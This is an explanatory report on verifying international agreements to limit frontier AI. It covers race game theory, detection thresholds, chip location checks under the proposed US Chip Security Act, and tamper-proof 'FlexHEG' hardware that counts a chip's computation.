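# International Control of Advanced AI: Verification Hardware, Global Institutions and Great-Power Stability

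## Why rival states would need to check each other's AI development

Under proposals for international control of advanced AI, states would agree to limit the most capable AI systems and check that other states comply. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines these "frontier" systems as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones across many tasks. Some proposals would only require developers to report large projects, while others would halt development altogether. Most focus on the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. All but the weakest proposals need verification, which means checking that a party does what it has promised without relying on its word. Researchers borrow terms from computer security, calling the party being checked the *prover* and the party checking it the *verifier*.

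The case for limits is that some of AI's dangers cross borders. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led from the think tank RAND, name two: AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and the loss of human control over AI systems. If one state takes precautions and its rival takes none, the careful state still faces the danger from the rival's systems and has also weakened its own industry. So a government might want mutual restraint and still refuse to go first.

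### The race as a game

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this dilemma using two countries, a leader and a follower, which each choose whether to pause or advance frontier development. Each cell below lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs combine the value of survival, the value of strategic control, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe, which Gan sets at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. The leader does better by advancing whether the follower pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6), and the same is true for the follower. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

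*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result with a shorter argument. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If that multiple is positive, a state that slows down alone loses security for as long as its rival keeps advancing.

Politicians in both countries have reasoned this way. Baker and colleagues quote a senior American legislator's worry that with aggressive regulation "we'll wind up ceding ground to China", and cite a Chinese debate in which failing to develop was seen as the greatest threat to security. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a coordinated slowdown, which leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported, because he saw AI leadership as a contest with China.

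Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad the parties think a loss of control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause, where superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe may exceed the value of winning. If both states rate that harm low, a race is the only stable outcome, especially when they are nearly level, and the prisoner's dilemma falls within this range. If they rate it higher, each prefers to pause provided the other does, and only mistrust prevents a joint pause. If they rate it higher still, each would pause whatever the other did. The model also includes a case in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard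 races to overtake it.

Where mistrust is the only obstacle to a pause, good evidence that the rival has paused may be enough by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence changes nothing unless cheating is also penalised. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements, government actions and opinion polls that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would bring the world closer to the first case. Trump's refusal is evidence against this, at least for Washington, though the two governments discussed AI at their summits that same year.

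### How much detection is enough

Suppose a government that cheats on an agreement gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 40 if the other side catches it, both relative to complying. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* on average, or 10 − 50*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 20%. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

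A verifier could therefore miss most violations and still make compliance the better choice. But the detection rate needed depends heavily on the size of the prize. With a prize of 90 and the same penalty, the threshold rises to about 69%. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would decide the contest permanently might put the prize at 1,000, in which case no detection rate below 96% would deter it.

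Under Gan's payoffs, a country expects to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is above about 32%. Compared with mutual restraint, undetected cheating gains 0.7 and detected cheating loses 1.5, so the threshold is 0.7 divided by the sum of the two, 2.2. The loss occurs even without sanctions, because the other country restarts its own programme and both return to the race.

That penalty deters cheating only if the injured country would actually restart, and it may not want to. In the table, a country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6 and one that restarts gets 1.0, so restarting is the better choice. But when Gan set the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, the leader preferred to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating. No amount of monitoring could deter cheating in the first 6.1 months of such a pause, because the threat to restart was not credible until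 safety research had made a race less dangerous.

Detection also has to come early. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind, and a secret sprint to catch a leader that had stopped would take 12 months, because much of the follower's progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, so two years in, the same sprint takes only 5.7 months. Catching it in time then requires more monitoring, and in Gan's main example the cost exceeds what either country gains from cooperation after month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the sprint takes 4.4 months from the outset, and deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan presents these dates as illustrations, and they depend on assumed national payoffs.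 The underlying mechanism, that a breakout gets faster if hardware keeps growing while capability stands still, looks more robust.

Verification that is good enough to deter a rival can still leave a country feeling unsafe. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. A government that thought a single successful breakout would be ruinous would want far better odds than deterrence requires. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) accordingly calls for reliable warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

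### Three degrees of centralisation

The number of frontier AI projects affects how hard they are to check. "Centralised development" means that there are very few of these projects, and covers three quite different arrangements.

The mildest case is the concentration that already exists. A few firms, most of them American or Chinese, train the leading models on chips from an even smaller set of manufacturers. Roussel and colleagues cite this concentration of computing infrastructure and talent to justify including only two players in their model. The concentration arose commercially, and no treaty maintains it.

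The other extreme is a single joint project. In the version Wasil and colleagues describe, states hand over certain kinds of advanced development to an international institution and ban the same work everywhere else. This would make one part of verification much simpler, because any comparable training run outside the project would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

Under joint approval, several developers keep working, but none may start a large project without a common authority's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four include some form of prior approval for training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlined a lighter arrangement that could develop into joint approval. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company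 supplying the computing power would check for that notice before granting access. A verifier under joint approval has the more intrusive job, because it must find out whether the project in the data centre is the one the authority approved.

### Why compute is the thing to count

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips. *Training* creates the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, using a vast body of data. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both consist of simple arithmetic on an enormous scale, measured in *FLOPs*. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication.

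The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Wasil and colleagues. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of that period, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so ten thousand of them would need about a month to reach 10^25.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons for controlling compute before anything else. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a government can deny someone a chip; and quantifiable, because rules can be written in terms of operations or chips. Data and algorithms are neither detectable nor excludable, since they fit on a small drive and anyone can copy them. Electricity is easy to measure but has countless other uses, so accounting for all of it would mean prying into far more of a country's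 economy.

The supply chain is a further advantage because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, it runs through a handful of companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processors to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a small number of sites could in principle count nearly every new AI chip in the world, and the parties could stop production there as a last resort.

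The United States already uses this bottleneck against China. Chhabra (2025), testifying before the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee for the AI company Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Under an agreement, China would have to accept checks that rely on the same bottleneck the United States uses to hold it back.

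Some AI rules already depend on how much compute is used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports above a compute threshold. Ansari points out that these rules relied on figures from developers, and that there was no independent technical means of checking them.

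A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful over time. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, while better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Baker and colleagues conclude that no regime could indefinitely stop violations that need only a set amount of compute. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier and gain time for defences before new capabilities spread. Ansari cites an estimate that metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, and judges that the supply chain may stay concentrated enough to make such controls practicable for only about that long.

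### Fingerprints, signatures and attestation

Counting chips does not reveal what they compute, and developers will not hand their models to a rival's inspectors. Cryptography offers a partial solution.

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, even the smallest change to the file produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. A developer could give a verifier a model's hash on the day training ends and keep the model secret. If the verifier later arranges a safety test, a hash of the tested model will show whether it is the one the developer declared.

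A *signing key* is a secret number that its holder uses to stamp messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a stamp is genuine and that the message has not changed since it was stamped.

*Attestation* combines these tools inside a device. The chip holds a signing key that its owner cannot read, and uses it to sign statements about its identity, software or activity. Baker and colleagues build on secure boot, a feature that allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could then make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating, for example, that a model with a given hash was produced from code and data with given hashes. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for safety evaluations with Anthropic and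 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

All of this depends on the key staying secret and the chip remaining free of tampering while both are in the prover's own building. A graduate student with a laptop broke the security of Intel's Trusted Platform Module in 2020, and state intelligence services have far greater resources. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed widely on whether hardware could support verification between states. Optimists estimated that reaching production at scale would take tens of millions of dollars and two years, while pessimists thought such verification was impossible.

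### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues turn the general aim into four claims. If all four hold, the prover cannot have broken the rules using large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

- **Declared uses are true.** A developer that reports training one model must not have trained another.
- **Declared uses comply.** A truthful report can still describe a breach, such as the release of a model without a required approval, in the hope that the verifier overlooks it.
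- **Known data centres are fully accounted for.** A prover might report 60% of a site's activity accurately and use the rest for a forbidden project.
- **No hidden capacity exists.** Neither secret data centres nor large scattered collections of chips may lie outside the declarations.

A verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check. If the verifier would catch 90% of false reports but only 20% of hidden data centres, a rational cheater would build a hidden data centre, so the detection rate that matters is 20%. Splitting a violation into several smaller ones, each below the threshold for its category, could raise or lower the chance of detection. Verifying compliance also doesn't show that the rule is a good one. A verifier might prove that a model stayed under a FLOP limit and learn nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

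### Six layers

Baker and colleagues look for several separate sources of evidence for each of the four claims and sort them into six *layers*. A layer is a set of similar methods that could support all four claims on its own if fully built.

Three layers are technical. On-chip security features produce the kind of signed records described above. Network taps copy the data passing between chips so an analyst can compare it with the declared work. One design for FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip with a supervising processor, also uses these taps. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, which should match the declared amount of computing.

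The other three rely on people, and states could start using them much sooner.

*Whistleblower programmes* would confidentially show employees some of what their employer has told the verifier, so that they could report anything false. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to meet staff regularly in person, because a state might cut its engineers off from the outside world. They also want anonymous channels and financial rewards. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting sanctions. After Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customer funds, the three people who had exposed it received $83 million in awards. Exposing one's own government is much more serious than exposing a bank, and financial rewards may not make up for the risk.

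Interviews are meant to draw out information that staff do not intend to disclose. If a group has agreed on a false story, each member must keep it consistent under questioning. Reliable lie detection would make interviews far more effective, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

*National intelligence* needs no cooperation from the prover. Spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations can provide evidence about all four claims. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Smaller states would have to trust that the United States and China had strong reasons to watch each other closely.

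These layers work better when more people are involved in a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centres. A violator can involve only a few vetted and closely watched people. It will need fewer still as AI takes over the engineering, though people will still have to do the construction work.

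### What redundancy buys

If each of the six layers independently caught 30% of violations, a violation would get past all six with probability 0.7^6, or about 0.12, so together they would catch about 88%. The 30% is an invented figure, because Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of the personnel layers unclear and found that many of the technical layers had not yet been built or stress-tested.

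The results compare fairly well with the deterrence thresholds. One layer with a 30% chance of detection would exceed the 20% threshold in the simple example. Two would reach 51%, which exceeds Gan's 32%. When the prize is 90, the threshold is 69%, and exceeding it would take four layers. But each layer must achieve its 30% against the violation the cheat chooses, which will be the one the verifier is least able to detect.

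The assumption that the layers are independent is fragile, and Baker and colleagues themselves call them only "largely independent". A hidden data centre full of older chips, for example, could weaken all three technical layers at once. The chips would lack the security features that on-chip checks need, and nobody can fit a tap or a power meter in a building that nobody knows about. All three layers would then depend on whether someone traced the chips after they left the factory. Similarly, a small, loyal team weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence together. If the technical layers fail together and the personnel layers fail together, the six layers behave like two, and the chance of detection drops from 88% to 51%. A common supplier could also link the layers if one hidden flaw affected both the prover's chips and the machines the verifier uses to analyse its data.

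A state that wants to defeat on-chip security may need people to find a flaw, alter a design or tamper with hardware. This dependence on people can help the verifier, because each of them is a possible witness. One chip manufacturing specialist told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing design normally passes through several layers of sign-off and leaves a paper trail.

Adding verification layers also increases false alarms. If each of six independent layers wrongly flags an honest state in 5% of inspection rounds, at least one will do so in about 26% of rounds. If the United States and China treated every flag as proof of cheating, they could wreck an agreement that both were keeping. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the specific point, then demand more intrusive checks on it, and only then seek a temporary shutdown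 of the suspect cluster or partial penalties.

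## Checking where chips are: location verification and the US Chip Security Act

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. As Ansari points out, the controls assume that someone can detect chips moving through third countries and confirm who ends up using them, but they provide no means of doing either.

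Smugglers have used that gap, though nobody knows the total volume. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants chips tracked, cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), a grand jury indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and the case added urgency to a chip-tracking bill in Congress.

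The proposed remedy is location verification, which would let a regulator confirm that an exported chip is still where its owner says it is. It is the simplest hardware check researchers have suggested for AI agreements, and the only one close to becoming a legal requirement.

### How a ping bounds a distance

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, or "ping". It needs a *landmark* (a trusted server at a known place) and a signing key inside the chip.

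1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
4. The regulator converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. The timing doesn't show direction, so the chip could be anywhere inside a circle of that radius. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. A cautious regulator might draw the circles larger, because radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly 300,000 km a second, and a chip using them could be up to 1,500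 km away and still reply in 10 milliseconds.

On real networks, bends in the cable, queues at routers and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the measured time, so a chip looks farther away than it is. An extra 4 milliseconds would widen the first circle from 1,000 km to 1,400 km. A smuggler can add delay on purpose, but that only makes the chip look farther from the approved site. The chip could look nearer only if its reply traveled faster than light does in the cable, or if it signed the number before receiving it, which it can't do because the number is random.

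Suppose an export licence covers a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. A landmark in Singapore might get replies in 2 milliseconds, which puts the chips within 200 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, or about 17 by the fastest radio link. A relay in Johor that passed the messages on to Shenzhen wouldn't shorten the delay, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

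The ping locates the key, so it locates the chip only as long as the key can't be removed from it. Anyone who extracted the key could load it into an ordinary computer in Johor, which would respond in 2 milliseconds while the chip itself worked in Shenzhen. This fraud is slow and expensive if every chip has its own key and a thief must open each chip to get it, but a software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would make it cheap.

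Pings also work less well near a border. A landmark in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from China, could rule out a move across the border only if replies came back within about 1.4 milliseconds, including all network and chip delays.

### When a chip does not answer

Sending no reply is easier for a smuggler than faking one. Chips can train a model over a data centre's internal network without any outside connection. But honest owners also have chips that don't reply, because they are broken, in a warehouse or in a facility kept off the internet for security. A missing reply therefore gives an investigator a reason to visit but doesn't prove smuggling.

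*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar conclusion. It compared methods on accuracy, security, whether a regulator could verify the result, and how easily a regulator could repeat them. It rated pings backed by physical inspections above inventory software, video inspections, other forms of geolocation and schemes in which owners mail chips in for examination. Inspections alone would cost more as the number of chips grew. CSET expects a ping system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

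CSET also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, however often it changes owner. If each seller tracks only its own customers, sellers can lose track of a chip at the second or third sale. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. By July the defence bill's Senate managers planned to include it in their version too, according to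 Sen. Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

On 8 December 2026 House Republicans released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages that would require businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The tracking requirement was then close to passage but not yet law. The article attributed the momentum behind the bill's chip measures to revelations about an affair between Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the company Megaspeed. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

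The fullest statement of its terms is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Huizenga's June text, though negotiators may have changed details since. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered AI chip that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The definition is broad, and Commerce could choose among very different checks:

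- **Audits.** Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the approved site.
- **Attestations.** A company based in the United States, or another that Commerce considers reliable, certifies that it can account for all its chips. This is a corporate statement, with none of the cryptography that the word implies in computer security.
- **Pings.** A landmark server checks location in the way described above.

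Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also satisfy the law without a single ping.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" in the first option. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or at very short notice. The amendment doesn't rule out surprise visits but doesn't require them.

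The bill has also become slower and less strict since its introduction. The deadlines below run from the date of enactment.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, but reporting optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
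| Adopting them, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Required | Optional | Optional |

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The first change appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from July 2025 that replaced 180 days with one year. The draft also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism, while the original required them to be "outfitted with" one. The new wording more easily covers checks from outside the chip, such as audits. If Commerce took all the time the June text allows, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment, or about the end of 2030.

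Other clauses narrow the law further. Commerce could not use it to require physical hardware changes for location checks, so any ping would have to use features the chips already have. The law exempts chips inside the United States and chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. Chips already abroad are covered only if they move again. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the department could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they burdened American competitiveness too heavily.

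The law would also miss some kinds of evasion. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The June text puts no duty on a manufacturer unless it also designs the chips, so in a case like this the duty would fall on the company doing the smuggling, as the chips' designer.

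### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view in an interview with MIT Technology Review that November. Foster said that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

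Both accounts come from interested parties, since Foster wants the bill to pass and the association represents companies that would bear its costs. Some public evidence favours Foster. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country the chips are in. But smugglers, unlike the customers who use this tool, would try to defeat it, and Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

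Much of the disagreement may be about what "feasible" means. An engineer could be confident of making a chip answer a timed message without knowing how well the system would resist a well-funded smuggler. The association's strongest point is that the methods are "untested". CSET's answer is a trial period in which companies test the methods they prefer before BIS decides whether to require any of them. This seems a better use of the first year than arguing over whether pings are possible, though it would leave the weaker methods in place for longer.

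### Backdoors and kill switches

Beijing had already objected to the idea of tracking. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected *backdoors* (hidden ways to bypass a device's security) in the H20, a reduced-performance chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and said publicly that it wanted no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

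Supporters of the Act have adopted that line. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes it approvingly and argues that the bill explicitly forbids all three. The June text is weaker, providing only that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable the chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. The clause is not a general ban on either, and another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched.

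A chip only has to sign a number to answer a ping, whereas a kill switch makes it carry out an outside command. But both rely on a key and software that the chip's owner cannot change, and a later update could turn the ping into a kill switch. A Chinese buyer has no easy way to check that this hasn't happened.

Some American proposals do go in that direction. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reliable location data could allow someone to deactivate chips found in countries under export controls. Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have that licence checked before it could connect. The next section covers hardware that enforces rules in this way. These proposals don't show that the H20 had a backdoor, but they do make it reasonable for Beijing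 to ask what a tracking system might become after a few years of updates.

Some American critics worry about security too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could compromise the systems that depend on these chips, including those of allied countries. The seriousness of the risk depends on the method, because a ping system adds software that responds to outside messages, whereas an audit adds no code to the chip. A ping system also creates a central database of where the world's AI chips are, which would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services.

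### From a one-sided tool to a mutual one

The Act is meant to help the United States compete with China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved it, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that "This is about winning the AI Arms Race." China would have no reason to cooperate with a system built for that purpose. The same technology could still help both sides if they used it to verify something else. Instead of showing BIS that a chip has not gone to China, it would show a verifier under a mutual agreement that every declared chip, in either country, was still at its declared site.

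A mutual system would first have to cover more chips than the Act does. The Act exempts chips inside the United States, so it would give China no information about American data centres. It also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies design and use at home. A mutual system would need a register of both countries' chips, ideally starting at the factory.

China would also have to trust the keys. Under the Act, the chip designer and the regulator are both American, and the adversary is a smuggler. Under a mutual agreement, the United States would also have to prove where its chips are, and it would have jurisdiction over the company that puts the keys in most of the chips. If Nvidia or an American agency kept copies of those keys, computers at a declared site could use them to respond to location checks in place of chips that had been moved to a secret site. Chinese engineers would need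 to confirm that each key was generated inside its chip and that no copy existed. American engineers would want the same assurance about Huawei's chips.

The landmarks raise a similar problem, because an operator could make one report a false time. The United States could put its own in Seoul, but a 10-millisecond reply to Seoul shows only that a chip is within 1,000 km, a radius that includes both Beijing and Shanghai. Confirming a particular site would require a landmark in China, quite possibly in a building that the Chinese government controls. A landmark there probably couldn't be completely protected against tampering. Ansari argues for a more modest standard modelled on nuclear inspection, in which interference leaves traces that an inspector can find.

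Owners would also need a reason to answer. Anyone in China who holds a smuggled chip would incriminate themselves by replying to a ping, so an agreement would probably have to legalise the chips they declare. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that better monitoring could reduce the need for export controls, although they expect governments to demand extremely high confidence before removing any. They also suggest that location checks could support agreements that limit advanced chips to actors who follow responsible standards. Such a system would be easier to build, but suppliers would still decide who qualified.

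Even a reciprocal system would have to deal with chips that stop responding. Suppose a country has a million registered H100s and 1% of them fail in an ordinary year. If nobody examined the failed chips, the government could report 10,000 working ones as broken and move them to a hidden site, where they could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a month. Inspectors would therefore have to collect or examine the chips reported as broken, which would take little effort compared with searching a country for secret data centres. The June text would let Commerce record the location and user of every exported chip covered by the law, but would not require it to. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could serve as the starting inventory for a future treaty.

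Location verification can't show what a chip is being used for. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and location checks will still find every chip at its approved address. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Under a treaty, a verifier might confirm that all 10,000 chips in a data centre were where they should be and still not know whether they had spent the past month answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

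## Chips that report and enforce rules: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

To find out what a chip has computed, a verifier needs records made close to the chip, but the prover owns the building, the network and usually the chip itself. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor whose design both sides can inspect. This *guarantee processor* would record the chip's work, sign statements about it and, if the parties wanted, block work that broke a rule. The proposal, usually shortened to FlexHEG, is called "flexible" because the parties could change the rules by updating software.

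The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) had already suggested building secure mechanisms into chips so that a software update could put new export rules into effect. FlexHEG is meant for a harder case, where neither side trusts the other's regulators. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages to be in international governance.

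In theory, a developer could replace the extra hardware with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

### Inside the box

The box holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. In the most secure version, everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour this placement because a single chip in a large cluster seems to be doing routine matrix multiplication whatever the project, while the traffic between chips shows how their work fits together.

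The guarantee processors also encrypt that traffic. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then creates a temporary key and sends it to those devices in a form that only they can unlock. Someone tapping the cable can't read the data, and an undeclared chip can't join the job. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100s would take processing equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%.

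A conductive mesh in the walls of the box could detect tampering. Drilling or cutting changes the mesh's electrical properties, and a battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power. When the sensors detect a break, the device wipes its secrets, including its signing key, so it can no longer produce valid signed statements. The parties could also choose to have the device destroy the AI chip. One method is to apply a high voltage that permanently alters thousands or millions of microscopic fuses spread across the chip. The tamper sensors and the wiping mechanism are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

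Heat and repairs make such a box hard to build. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to get through a wall designed to keep tools out. Large clusters also break down often. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Technicians couldn't open a sealed box to replace a part without setting off the sensors. A box holding many chips could include spares, but an attacker who broke into it would get all the chips at once.

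The last element is the compulsory update. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processor blocks the chip unless the owner installs new firmware (built-in software) every three months. The processor accepts an update only if enough authorised parties have signed it, such as five out of seven governments. A short interval lets the parties fix a security flaw or tighten a rule quickly, but creates more work for operators, especially in data centres kept off the internet.

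### Following one claim from chip to certificate

Suppose a developer has to prove that it trained a model with less than 10^25 FLOP, but doesn't want to reveal how much less. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method that works roughly like this:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear out old data. Each guarantee processor starts a log, with an entry for its own chip set to zero.
2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor adds the operations to that entry.
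3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving processor copies any entries it lacks. Where both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher number.
5. When training ends, a guarantee processor adds up the entries behind the finished model. If the total is below 10^25, it signs a certificate saying so, which can include the model's hash.

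The verifier sees only the certificate. The logs stay inside the devices, so the verifier never learns the exact total or how the developer organised the training.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double-counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, making 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips in a large training run already exchange.

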